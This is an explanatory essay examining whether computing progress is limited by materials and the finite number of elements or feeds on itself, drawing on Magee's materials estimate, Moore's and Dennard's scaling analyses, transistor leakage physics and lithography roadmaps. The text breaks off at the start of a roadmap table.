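# Whether computing progress feeds on itself or is limited by materials and the finite number of elements

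## The two claims about computing progress

Computers have improved for more than sixty years at a rate that few other technologies have matched, and there are two common explanations. One is that advances in materials science let engineers build ever smaller structures out of silicon, metals and insulators. People who hold this view expect the improvements to run out because the number of chemical elements is finite. The other is that computing feeds on itself, because better computers, and lately artificial intelligence (AI), help engineers build the next ones. People who hold that view expect progress to continue and perhaps speed up.

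### What a chip is and how manufacturers make one

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. In the standard design, current flows through a channel of silicon between two contacts. A metal electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin layer called the gate insulator. A voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. The *Semiconductor Glossary* (2022) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines an integrated circuit as several to billions of transistors combined on a chip. Metal wiring, called the interconnect, joins the transistors so that together they can store information and do arithmetic.

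Silicon suits this work because it is a semiconductor, which means it conducts electricity under some conditions and blocks it under others. *How are microchips made?*, by the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes the manufacturing process. Manufacturers melt sand, extract pure silicon, draw it into a rod up to 30 centimetres across and slice the rod into thin discs called wafers. They deposit a thin film on the wafer, cover it with a light-sensitive coating and shine ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, a step known as lithography. Then they etch away the material that the coating no longer protects. They also dope parts of the silicon, adding impurities to change how it conducts. They repeat these steps hundreds of times, first to make the transistors and then the metal wiring, and finally cut the wafer into chips.

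Designing a circuit is separate from manufacturing it. Designers arrange the components, test the arrangement in simulation and send the factory a file of the physical layout. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* says this takes a year or longer for the most advanced chips. A new wiring metal or a shorter wavelength of light is a process innovation, a change in how the factory makes the chip. The materials explanation doesn't cover design changes, such as a better arrangement of the same transistors. The industry sells its manufacturing improvements in generations called process nodes, with names such as "5 nm". A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre, but the names stopped matching any length on the chip years ago.

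### Four ways to measure progress

The oldest measure is the number of transistors on a chip. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that this number doubles about every two years. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. NVIDIA reports 336 billion for its 2026 Rubin processor, but that processor joins two pieces of silicon in one package.

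A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs each second. These are usually floating-point operations, the arithmetic used in scientific programs and AI models. Rubin performs up to 50 million billion a second, but only with very coarse four-bit numbers. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, so a speed figure means little unless the number format is also given.

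Energy per operation determines how much computing a power supply can support and how much heat the chip must shed. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, which doubles it in about two years.

Price-performance, the measure buyers care about most, is the amount of computing done per unit of money. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares NVIDIA's P100 processor, from 2016, with its recent GB300. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing.

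For decades these measures rose together, because a smaller transistor also worked faster and used less power. That link, known as Dennard scaling, broke in the mid-2000s, when chips could no longer shed the heat. Richard Jones writes in *Moore's Law, past and future* that miniaturisation accounts for only a fraction of the gain in NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI processor of 2022. More efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic account for much of the rest.

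So how much of the progress is due to materials depends on how progress is measured. *Diminishing returns in machine learning part 1*, a forum post by Brian, argues that transistor density mostly reflects materials science, while most of the hardware gains in machine learning came from how designers organised specialised chips. The post also forecast that AI progress was about to slow, but that forecast has not held up.

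### A statement of the materials claim

*Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (Aimone, 2017) claims that the growth described by Moore's law "was driven by advances in materials science". Aimone, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reasons that transistor density limited the power of computers from the start, and that density rose because engineers kept finding better ways to manipulate silicon. The paper names lithography and new design tools as the means, and neither is a material, so "materials science" here covers nearly the whole craft of making transistors smaller. Counting only cases where a new substance replaced an old one would attribute a smaller share of the growth to materials.

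Aimone doubted that materials could sustain this progress. Carbon nanotubes and superconductors, two candidates to replace silicon, have theoretical limits only slightly better than those of existing chips, and Aimone expected perhaps two or three more generations of shrinking. This forecast was nearly right. Jones estimates that the minimum area of a transistor kept falling for about a decade after 2009 and has levelled off markedly with the "2 nm" node.

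The same paper proposes a feedback loop as the successor to Moore's law. Miniaturised electronics let neuroscientists record thousands of neurons at once, and faster computers help analyse the recordings. The findings suggest new algorithms and chip architectures, which improve computing and so help the next round of neuroscience. The loop requires no new material, although Aimone expected new algorithms to eventually create demand for new kinds of devices.

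Aimone acknowledged that if imitating the brain yields only a single jump in efficiency, it cannot replace decades of steady doubling, and that there was no agreed measure to tell a single jump from steady growth. Progress since then gives this particular loop little support. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, trains layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, and Aimone noted that it drew mostly on neuroscience from the 1940s and 1950s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes AI progress chiefly to scale, reporting that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Computing and AI may well reinforce each other, but new knowledge of the brain has not been the main link between them.

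A blog post from the year before, *Moore's Law and AI* (2016), started from the same worry about materials but drew a gloomier conclusion. It said the physical problems at nanometre scale could take decades to overcome, asked how that would affect AI, and urged planners to invest in physicists, chemists and materials scientists. The shrinking of transistors did slow down, but the price-performance of AI chips has still risen by about 49% a year since 2023. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) offers a reason, arguing that earlier warnings about the end of Moore's law failed because advances came from device design, circuits, software and architecture as well as materials.

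### What people mean by "finite elements"

The phrase runs together three arguments that need different evidence.

One claim is that the finite number of elements limits computing progress. Only some elements are usable, meaning stable, safe to handle, compatible with chip manufacturing and available in sufficient quantity. If engineers combine a finite number of ingredients in structures of limited size, they can make only a finite number of materials. One of those must be the best for any given job, and once engineers have found it, they can gain nothing more by changing materials. This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't establish when the gains will end. The usual reply, based on a count by the economist Paul Romer, is that the elements allow far too many recipes for any search to try them all.

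Another argument is that some physical limits apply to every compound, so they would remain however long the list was. No layer can be thinner than one atom, and problems start well before that. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay that predicts diminishing returns in chips, describes transistors as dozens of atoms wide and points out that smaller ones leak more current, which wastes energy and causes errors. How close chips are to a limit depends heavily on the measure, though. Transistors have little room left to shrink, but energy per operation could still fall a great deal. Jones notes that present chips use several orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for an ordinary logic operation.

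The last argument is that people try the promising options early, so each further improvement takes more work to find. This would be true even if the supply of materials had no end. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* also makes this argument. The industry has been tinkering for over 60 years and has, for example, already considered X-rays for printing circuits and rejected them twice. The essay acknowledges that the timing is uncertain and allows perhaps 30 more years before progress ends. Of the three arguments, this is the one that a feedback loop could answer directly, because better computers might reduce the work of searching, even though they cannot add elements to the periodic table or make atoms smaller.

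Much of what limits computers goes beyond the supply of elements. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reviews limits in manufacturing, energy, physical space, the effort of designing and checking circuits, and algorithms, and describes how engineers got around some of them. Design effort and algorithms have no obvious connection with the supply of elements. Kressel, in an essay for the OECD, accepts that any established line of innovation eventually reaches diminishing returns, but he considers fears of stagnating computing power premature because other innovations continue to improve the performance of whole systems.

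### What people mean by "self-accelerating"

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year. The transistor counts above rose by about 41% a year on average. On that trend, a chip would have gained about a thousand transistors in the first year and about 17 billion in the last. The doubling time stays the same throughout, although the curve looks like acceleration on an ordinary graph.

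The stronger claim is that growth accelerates. The yearly growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The futurist Ray Kurzweil makes this claim about computing in his law of accelerating returns.

*Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's essay, gives the basic example of a feedback loop in chip-making. Companies use their computers to write better design software and factory-control programs, which help produce better computers. This loop causes growth, but the shape of the growth curve depends on how strongly each improvement helps the next.

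An invented example shows the difference. Let *P* be the power of a computer, starting at 1, and let each generation add *P* raised to the exponent *k*. The value of *k* sets how strongly the computer's present power affects the next gain.

| Strength of the loop | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.3 | falls from 100% to 36% |
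| *k* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | stays at 100% |
| *k* = 1.25 | 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 30.1 | 100.6 | rises from 100% to 234% |

Computing progress feeds on itself in every row, but the percentage growth rate rises only in the bottom one. In the top row, doubling a computer's power makes the next gain only 41% larger, so percentage growth fades even though the computer keeps contributing to its own improvement. In the middle row, doubling the power doubles the next gain, which produces steady exponential growth.

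Some writers think real progress resembles the upper rows. *The Singularity is not coming* grants that each discovery gives later researchers better tools and that science's computing power has grown exponentially, but concludes that scientific understanding has advanced roughly linearly. *Why AI may not foom* says there is a decent chance that even an AI system able to improve itself would grow at a smooth exponential rate or more slowly. Neither essay denies that progress feeds on itself, but both question how strong the effect is, which has to be measured.

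The curve also does not prove that progress feeds on itself. A company that enlarged its research staff every year might produce the middle row without any help from its own computers. Jones describes Moore's law as an organising principle for an industry and its suppliers, and so partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Short records can also be misleading. Epoch AI reports that the price-performance of AI chips grew by an average of 49% a year, but it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Most of the change came from one product generation replacing another, which could be mistaken for accelerating growth in a record of only three years.

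### Where the claims conflict

The two claims often do not conflict. The materials claim describes what an improvement consisted of, and the feedback claim describes how people came to make it. If a chemist uses a simulation to find a better insulator, the improvement is in materials, and computing helped produce it. The claims can also hold for different periods or different parts of the machine. In Aimone's paper, for example, materials explain past progress and a feedback loop is supposed to drive future progress. The claims conflict when they are used as forecasts, since progress cannot both slow because good materials are running out and speed up because computers keep improving the search for materials and the design of new machines. Which of these happens depends on whether the help from better computers grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

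Three questions help apply these claims to particular cases. The first is how much of the gain came from materials. Any answer needs a stated measure of progress and a decision on whether lithography counts. Christopher Magee's estimate that materials supplied about two-thirds of computing's progress from 1965 to 2005 is only as reliable as its distinction between materials and design. The second question is what set the limit. It may have been a shortage of some element or a property of atoms, or equally heat, the price of a factory or the labour of design. The third is whether computing helped to produce the next advance. Engineers have used computers at almost every stage for decades, so their use alone is weak evidence. Better evidence would show whether computers made an advance sooner or cheaper, and whether that saving grew from one generation to the next.

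## An estimate that materials supplied two-thirds of the progress from 1965 to 2005

The main quantitative support for the materials claim is an estimate by Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Magee (2009), *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development*, credited materials and process innovations together with two-thirds of the progress from 1965 to 2005. A journal version, *The role of materials innovation in overall technological development*, followed in 2010. Magee (2010), a lecture with the same title as the 2009 paper, gives the steps of the calculation. Magee tied the work to a project on materials innovation financed by Robert W. Gore, chairman of the materials company W. L. Gore & Associates. One of the project's stated aims was to make the benefits of materials innovation known, which is a reason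 to look closely at what Magee counted as a material.

### Six levels of technical change

Magee began by sorting technical changes into a hierarchy, with an example from computing for each level.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Improving a material or process | Purer silicon |
| Substituting a material or process | Silicon in a single crystal instead of many small ones |
| Redesigning a component | Design of semiconductor devices |
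| Redesigning the system | Fully modular processors |
| Changing the physical phenomenon | Transistors instead of vacuum tubes |
| Changing how the system operates | Software on integrated circuits |

Magee counts the top two rows as materials and process innovation. The boundaries are debatable. A materials scientist might count the transistor as a materials innovation because it depends on semiconductors, but Magee lists it as a change of phenomenon. This choice doesn't affect the estimate, since transistors had replaced vacuum tubes in computers before 1965.

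Magee then measured the progress of computing as a whole in millions of instructions per second per dollar, a form of price-performance. He measured progress at the lower levels, where materials and processes dominate, by the number of transistors on a chip. He compared the two growth rates to estimate the share of overall progress that came from the lower levels. Few industries have kept such a record of lower-level progress, so Magee described his estimates for other fields as speculative. He put the share at at least 20% in every field he examined and possibly 80% or more in energy storage.

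### The calculation

By Magee's figures, computation per dollar grew by about 50% a year from 1965 to 2005, and transistors per chip grew by about 42% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 84%, the share of all the progress attributed to better chips. The other 16% is attributed to everything else, such as the arrangement of processors.

Some of the 84% came from design, because engineers learned to lay out transistors and circuits in less space. Magee estimated this contribution at about four doublings, all before 1973, and converted it to 8% a year over the whole period. Subtracting 8 from 42 leaves 34, which is 68% of 50, or slightly more than two-thirds.

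Strictly speaking, yearly percentages can't be subtracted like this, because growth factors multiply. Growth of 42% combined with growth of 8% makes 53%, not 50%. Doublings can be added and subtracted because a count of doublings is a logarithm, so redoing the calculation in doublings checks the arithmetic.

| | From the yearly rates | From the forty-year totals |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 23.4 doublings | 29.9 doublings |
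| Transistors per chip | 20.2 | 24.8 |
| Device design | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Remainder for materials and process | 16.2 (69%) | 20.8 (70%) |

The right-hand column uses Magee's totals for the period, a billion-fold gain in computation per dollar and a roughly 30 million-fold gain in transistors. The columns differ because growth of 50% a year for forty years would give only an 11-million-fold gain. Magee's rates are probably logarithmic, and such rates are lower than the equivalent ordinary percentages. The share is nearly the same in both columns. The transistor total is about right. Moore's most complex chip of 1965 had around 60 components, and in 2005 the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reported that Intel would soon sell one with 1.72 billion transistors, about 29 million times as many.

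The choice of measures is more open to doubt than the arithmetic. A bigger chip can hold more transistors, but it also costs more. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) puts the growth in chip area at about 20% a year in the period to 1975, while the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon stayed roughly constant. At that rate, area alone supplied about 2.6 doublings of the transistor count in a decade, and Magee's method counts them as progress per dollar. Transistor counts also understate progress in one respect, because they leave out the faster switching of smaller transistors.

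Instructions per second also leave out better algorithms, which do the same job with fewer instructions. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* argues that the practical measure is how efficiently a computer solves a problem. By that standard, total progress would be larger and materials would account for a smaller share of it.

### Moore's own division of the gains

More than thirty years earlier, Gordon Moore had similarly divided the growth in components per chip since 1959 by source, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Doubling every year implied 16 doublings, or a gain of about 65,000-fold.

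Moore could measure two of the causes. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and the lines of the circuit pattern had narrowed from about 25 micrometres (millionths of a metre) in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Finer lines shrink a component in both directions, so density rises with the square of the reduction, and Moore's trend line gave a 32-fold gain from this source. Together, the two causes explained a 640-fold gain, which left a factor of about 100 that Moore attributed to "device and circuit cleverness".

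| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | about 100-fold | 6.6 | 42% |

Cleverness contributed more than either of the other two. Much of it went into removing wasted space, such as the gaps that isolated components from each other. By 1975 little wasted space was left. In the newest memory chips, which stored data in charge-coupled devices, the working parts already lay side by side, and Moore expected at most another fourfold gain. He forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade.

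The slowdown began immediately. Moore (2006) explains in *Moore's Law at 40* that the charge-coupled memories lost data because of radiation from their own packaging, and Intel gave them up after its first such product.

Magee's four doublings come from this history. Components per chip were doubling every year, and Moore attributed roughly half of the growth to clever design. The eight years from 1965 to 1973 would therefore give four doublings from design. Semiconductor Digest converts Moore's breakdown into yearly rates of 25% from finer features, 20% from larger chips and 33% from design. Growing 33% a year for a decade also gives about four doublings.

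The result depends heavily on the period. Design supplied about 42% of the growth in components from 1959 to 1975, but only 4 of the 25 doublings between 1965 and 2005, because the tighter packing came early and components kept shrinking for another thirty years. Design has been the larger source of gains since 2012, so a study of those years would produce a different result.

Both accounts also rely on a remainder. Moore measured chip area and line width and called the rest of the chip's progress cleverness. Magee used Moore's estimate of the design contribution and assigned the rest to materials and processes. Anything that neither of them measured was therefore counted as cleverness or as materials and processes.

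### Process innovation and new materials

To justify his remainder, Magee cited a 2005 study by Walsh and colleagues of the skills that companies need to compete in semiconductors. He listed ten skills from it and judged that only one, device design, had nothing to do with materials. Some of the other nine plainly involve materials, such as inorganic chemistry and crystalline materials, but batch processing, controlled environments and large-scale production are ways of running a factory. The list also doesn't measure how much any of these skills added to performance, and a company may need a skill just to stay in business.

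Lithography isn't on the list and counts towards the materials share only because it isn't device design, yet it may account for most of that share. In *Long-Term Productivity Mechanisms of the Semiconductor Industry*, Goodall, Fandel and Huff attribute the rise in transistor density "almost completely" to advances in lithography, with deposition, etching and measurement improving to keep up. All three worked at International SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip manufacturers.

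If lithography counts as equipment engineering, the share for materials and the other processes falls from about 70% to 14% or 27%. This assumes that finer lines raised density by 25% a year throughout the forty years, a trend that Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, found had held almost exactly for 35 years. That growth amounts to 12.9 doublings. Subtracting them from Magee's remainder leaves a little over 3 doublings using the yearly rates (14%), or about 8 using the forty-year totals (27%). Even these shares may be too high, since the industry later began introducing new generations every two years instead of every three.

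This recount undercounts materials in one respect, because lithography itself uses them. The light-sensitive coating on the wafer is a chemical product, and the project that Gore financed published a history of one important kind. In an interview for Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's law extended*, Moore said that lenses become opaque at wavelengths below 193 nm and that no optical materials were left for going shorter. The industry got around this by developing machines that use only mirrors. Still, most of the lithography improvements that Semiconductor Digest lists concern light, optics and process control, and better coatings are one item among several. Materials' share of the progress is probably well below two-thirds, though nobody has divided up lithography carefully enough to give a figure.

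Materials can also improve without a new substance, as silicon did. Moore recalls that in 1959 wafers were three-quarters of an inch across, and that he had shown anything larger would produce no working chips because the crystal deteriorated so quickly. By 2005 manufacturers were using 300 mm silicon wafers, nearly 12 inches across. Fewer defects in the silicon also allowed larger chips.

For most of the period the other ingredients hardly changed either. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) reports that the leading chips of 1995, thirty years into Magee's forty, still had mainly aluminium wiring, with some copper and titanium added, and still used silicon dioxide as the insulation between wiring layers. New substances came into wider use near the end of the period. By the 90 nm generation, Moore listed nickel silicide, silicon-germanium, copper and tantalum nitride, and he wrote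 that such complex systems of materials had become necessary to keep components shrinking. New materials were therefore becoming more important as Magee's period ended, which fits Magee's more speculative finding that the contribution of materials and processes to technology in general had risen in recent decades.

Magee's estimate combines two kinds of change that the industry's planners separate. Allan (2010), in a presentation of the industry's technology roadmap, distinguishes "geometrical scaling", the continued shrinking of features, from "equivalent scaling", which covers new device structures, other process techniques and new materials. Most of Magee's two-thirds would count as geometrical scaling. His figure is good evidence that better manufacturing supplied most of the gain, but not that new elements or compounds did.

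### Magee's view of growth and limits

Magee's own model of progress has no point at which materials run out. Let *F* be a technology's capability, such as computation per dollar, and *t* the time. Magee proposes that

d*F*/d*t* = *αF*, which gives *F* = *F*₀ exp[*α*(*t* − *t*₀)],

where *F*₀ is the capability at the starting time *t*₀ and *α* is the growth rate. The reasoning is that present capability reflects what engineers already know, and that what they know determines how much they can add next. This is the case *k* = 1 from the earlier example of feedback loops, in which growth is steady and does not accelerate.

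The usual alternative is a logistic curve, which looks much the same at first but flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, applied one to the data Moore had in 1965. It implied that chips would never reach 10,000 components, but by 2008 they had about a billion. Magee also examined 45 measures of performance across many technologies and saw signs of a limit in only three. He acknowledges that fundamental limits exist but says people have generally "grossly underestimated" how far away they are.

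When Robert Doering joined Texas Instruments, chip features were about 2 micrometres wide, and engineers predicted that lithography with light would stop working at about 1 micrometre. By the time of Doering's account in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), it had reached roughly 0.1 micrometres.

Past warnings were premature, but the next one could still be right, and transistors have since come much closer to their minimum size. Tighter packing of components and higher yield, the proportion of chips that work, both clearly gave diminishing returns during Magee's forty years. According to Semiconductor Digest, yield for leading products was often 20–40% in the 1970s and reached 80–90% in the 1990s, which left little room for improvement. Neither case involved a shortage of elements, and progress continued by other means. Magee's work therefore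 supports the first half of the materials argument, if "materials" includes manufacturing processes, but not the second half, that a finite stock of materials must soon end progress.

His equation doesn't establish that computers speed up their own improvement, either. Magee finds exponential growth in more than forty cases, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year. Batteries improve at about 4% a year, even though better batteries don't help engineers design the next ones. The feedback in the model comes from knowledge building on knowledge. Help from computers might partly explain why *α* is so high for computing, but Magee doesn't try to isolate that effect. He points instead to two properties of the technology. Electronics improves as it gets smaller, whereas a wind turbine that improved by getting bigger would soon have to be kilometres high. Engineers can also develop and test the parts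 of an information system separately, which makes each round of improvement faster.

Magee rejects the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, on the grounds that computing had followed a similar trend for fifty years before Moore's prediction. Moore gives the idea more weight, writing that once companies recognised that a new generation arrived every three years, they moved to every two years to get ahead of their competitors.

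The chip industry's spending on research and development also rose, by Magee's figures, from $125 million in 1965 to $28 billion in 2004. He treats the increase mainly as an effect of progress, noting that drug companies raised their spending even more, from $150 million to $51 billion, while their products improved by less than 1% a year. The comparison shows that higher spending alone doesn't produce fast progress, but chips might still have improved more slowly on the 1965 budget.

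## The shrinking silicon transistor

Most of the manufacturing progress in Magee's estimate came from making the silicon transistor smaller. Between the early 1970s and 2005, the transistor's channel shrank to about a hundredth of its original length. Dennard scaling, the link between smaller size, higher speed and lower power, lasted until engineers could no longer lower the voltage.

### Dennard's scaling rules

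In 1970 managers at IBM asked a research group to develop memory that cost a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousand times cheaper than the main memory of the day. That meant shrinking transistors fivefold, to channels about 1 micrometre long. Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*, recalls that the group scaled down a transistor it already understood instead of designing a new one. It kept the transistor's internal electric field constant so that the small version would be as reliable as the large one.

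An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance. An engineer who divides every length by a factor κ (kappa) must therefore divide the voltage by κ too. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out the consequences:

- Capacitance, the charge a component stores per volt, depends on its area divided by the thickness of its insulator. The area falls by κ² and the thickness by κ, so capacitance falls by κ.
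- Current falls by κ, in step with the voltage.
- Delay is the time needed to charge the next component. It equals voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it falls by κ.
- Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ². Each transistor also occupies κ² less area, which leaves the power per unit area unchanged.

A typical generation had a κ of 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012).

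| Quantity | Multiply by | For κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, including insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage and current | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Concentration of doping atoms | κ | 1.4 |
| Transistors per unit area | κ² | 1.96 |
| Delay | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation therefore fitted almost twice as many transistors on a chip of about the same size and cost. The transistors ran 40% faster, and the chip needed no extra cooling. Five such generations would multiply density by 29 and speed by 5.4, and cut the energy a transistor uses each time it switches about 156-fold. Nothing in the table requires a new element, because only the dimensions and proportions of the silicon, its oxide and the doping atoms change.

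Dennard's group tested the rules by building transistors with insulators 100 nm and 20 nm thick, a scaling factor, κ, of 5. When they shrank the voltage and current scales fivefold, the two sets of measurements nearly coincided. Critchlow quotes Dennard recalling that when he presented the work in 1972, much of the audience laughed at the idea of a 20 nm insulator, because many engineers thought 100 nm was close to the practical limit. By the late 1990s companies were developing chips with insulators about 4 nm thick.

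Computers contributed to this work, but not to its central idea. Dennard and Gaensslen derived the scaling theory in a few days, when engineers still did such calculations on slide rules. The group then used a computer simulation of current flow to predict how short a channel could be before the transistor stopped switching properly. They found the simulation "particularly valuable" for comparing designs.

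### Why the voltage stopped falling

Manufacturers didn't follow the rules strictly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1970s until the late 1980s, largely because customers wanted new chips to work with the ones they already had. Power per circuit rose, and the industry limited the increase by adopting a circuit design called CMOS. It pairs an n-type transistor, in which electrons carry the current, with a p-type transistor, in which the gaps left by missing electrons carry it. One of the two is normally off, so current flows mainly while the circuit is switching.

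Voltages then fell to 3.3, 2.5 and, by the late 1990s, 1.8 volts, before levelling off near 1 volt. The chip company Rambus reports a general consensus that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007.

The obstacle was leakage. A transistor's threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which significant current starts to flow. Below it, the current falls steeply but never reaches zero. Dennard and colleagues had already noted in 1974 that this behaviour did not scale.

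The gate controls an energy barrier between the two contacts. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, and the share able to cross a barrier of height *E* is proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, accordingly gives the leakage of a switched-off transistor as

*I*(off) = *I*₀ exp(−*qV*ₜ/*mkT*),

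where *V*ₜ is the threshold voltage, *I*₀ is the current at threshold and *q* is the charge on an electron. The number *m* is at least 1 and allows for the part of the gate's voltage that never reaches the barrier. Lowering the threshold by Δ*V* multiplies the leakage by exp(*q*Δ*V*/*mkT*). Setting that factor to 10 gives

Δ*V* = *m* (*kT*/*q*) ln 10.

At 27 °C, *kT*/*q* is 25.9 millivolts and ln 10 is 2.303. A perfect transistor, with *m* equal to 1, therefore leaks ten times as much current each time its threshold voltage is lowered by 60 millivolts.

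Applying Dennard's rules to a threshold of 0.4 volts means dividing it by 1.4, which lowers it by 114 millivolts. Even a perfect transistor then leaks about 80 times as much, and the chip has twice as many transistors. Taur estimated that on a chip with 100 million transistors, each could leak only a few hundred-millionths of an ampere on average, for a total of a few amperes. That limit kept the threshold at or above roughly 0.2 volts on a hot chip. It also kept the supply near 1 volt, because circuits slow down when the threshold is too large a fraction of the supply voltage.

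Neither *kT*/*q* nor ln 10 depends on any property of silicon. Every switch that works by raising a barrier against heat-driven electrons has the same limit at the same temperature, whatever elements it is made from.

Materials affect *m*. In a conventional flat transistor, *m* equals 1 plus a term that shrinks when the insulator is thinner or responds more strongly to an electric field. Materials also affect *I*₀, but the threshold depends only on the logarithm of *I*₀, so a material with a tenfold lower *I*₀ would allow a one-time threshold reduction of 60 to 100 millivolts.

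Engineers have already achieved most of the improvement available from *m*, mainly by changing the transistor's shape. In the 2010s manufacturers turned the flat channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In the newest production transistors, the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) gives typical values of 80–100 millivolts per tenfold change in current for flat transistors and 65–85 for fins. IBM's latest experimental device measures 68–70, which leaves at most 10 millivolts to gain.

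Cooling would help more, because the limit drops to about 15 millivolts in liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C. IBM studied chips at that temperature in the 1970s. Taur lists cooling among several remedies and warns that they generally add complexity or reduce density.

Power per unit area is the number of transistors in that area, times the capacitance of each, times the clock rate, times the voltage squared. With the voltage fixed and κ = 1.4, it nearly doubles each generation if the clock keeps speeding up, and still rises by 40% if the clock rate stays the same. Three decades after the original paper, Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected the results of further constant-voltage shrinking in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*. Chips went on gaining transistors, but the improvements in speed and energy use that came with them were much smaller than before.

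### How small transistors are now

Silicon's crystal structure repeats every 0.54 nm. The table compares this distance with the main dimensions of a "2 nm" chip, the most advanced generation in production. The spacings come from Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) and the sheet thickness from More Than Moore. The gate length is a rough typical value.

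| Feature of a "2 nm" chip | Size | Crystal repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch, from the centre of one gate to the next | 48 nm | 88 |
| Wire pitch, from the centre of one wire to the next | 22 nm | 41 |
| Gate length | about 15 nm | 28 |
| Thickness of a silicon sheet | about 5 nm | 9 |

Node names no longer match any length on the chip, and the lengths they give are much smaller than the chip's actual features. IBM's newest process is called 0.7 nm, a length that would span little more than one repeat of the silicon crystal. The "0.3 nm" generation is planned for 2038, and that length would span about half a repeat.

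Transistors run into difficulties well before any part is one atom across. When the channel is too short, the electric field from the drain, the contact where current leaves, overrides the gate's control of the barrier to current flow. Taur calculated that flat silicon transistors at room temperature could have channels as short as about 20 nm. The thin silicon sheets in today's chips allow somewhat shorter gates because no part of the silicon is far from the gate. The gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, must also leave room for a metal contact and insulation on either side, so it is about three times the gate length.

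The gate insulator had thinned to a few atoms at about the time voltages stopped falling, so manufacturers replaced its silicon dioxide with hafnium oxide.

### Printing with shorter wavelengths

Lithography sets how finely a factory can print. The smallest feature is roughly a constant times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. For years the leading factories used 193 nm ultraviolet light, with water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture. One exposure could print features down to about 38 nm. To go smaller, factories used several exposures for a single layer, which added cost and errors.

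The solution was extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use it. In each machine, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles that emits the light.

These machines use mirrors instead of lenses and keep them in a vacuum, because air absorbs the light. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. A pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, roughly half the wavelength, so the weak reflections from all the pairs reinforce each other. Even so, a good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, and less than 3% is left after ten mirrors.

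Particular elements matter here because tin plasma emits strongly at a wavelength that molybdenum and silicon mirrors reflect well, and few combinations would work. The wavelength has stayed the same, and later gains have come from optics. According to Always Be Curious, machines with an aperture of 0.33 print features of 13 nm, while ASML's newest, with bigger mirrors and an aperture of 0.55, reach 8 nm. Intel accepted the first commercial machine of the newer type in December 2025. A proposed aperture of 0.75 would give nearly 6 nm by the same formula.

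### The roadmap to 2038

Much of the industry plans by a roadmap that imec publishes. The 2026 version names its generations in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 stands for "1.4 nm". The density of each generation depends largely on the gate pitch and the height of a standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers build logic circuits. The figures below come from Always Be Curious and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), and the density is calculated from them.

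| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
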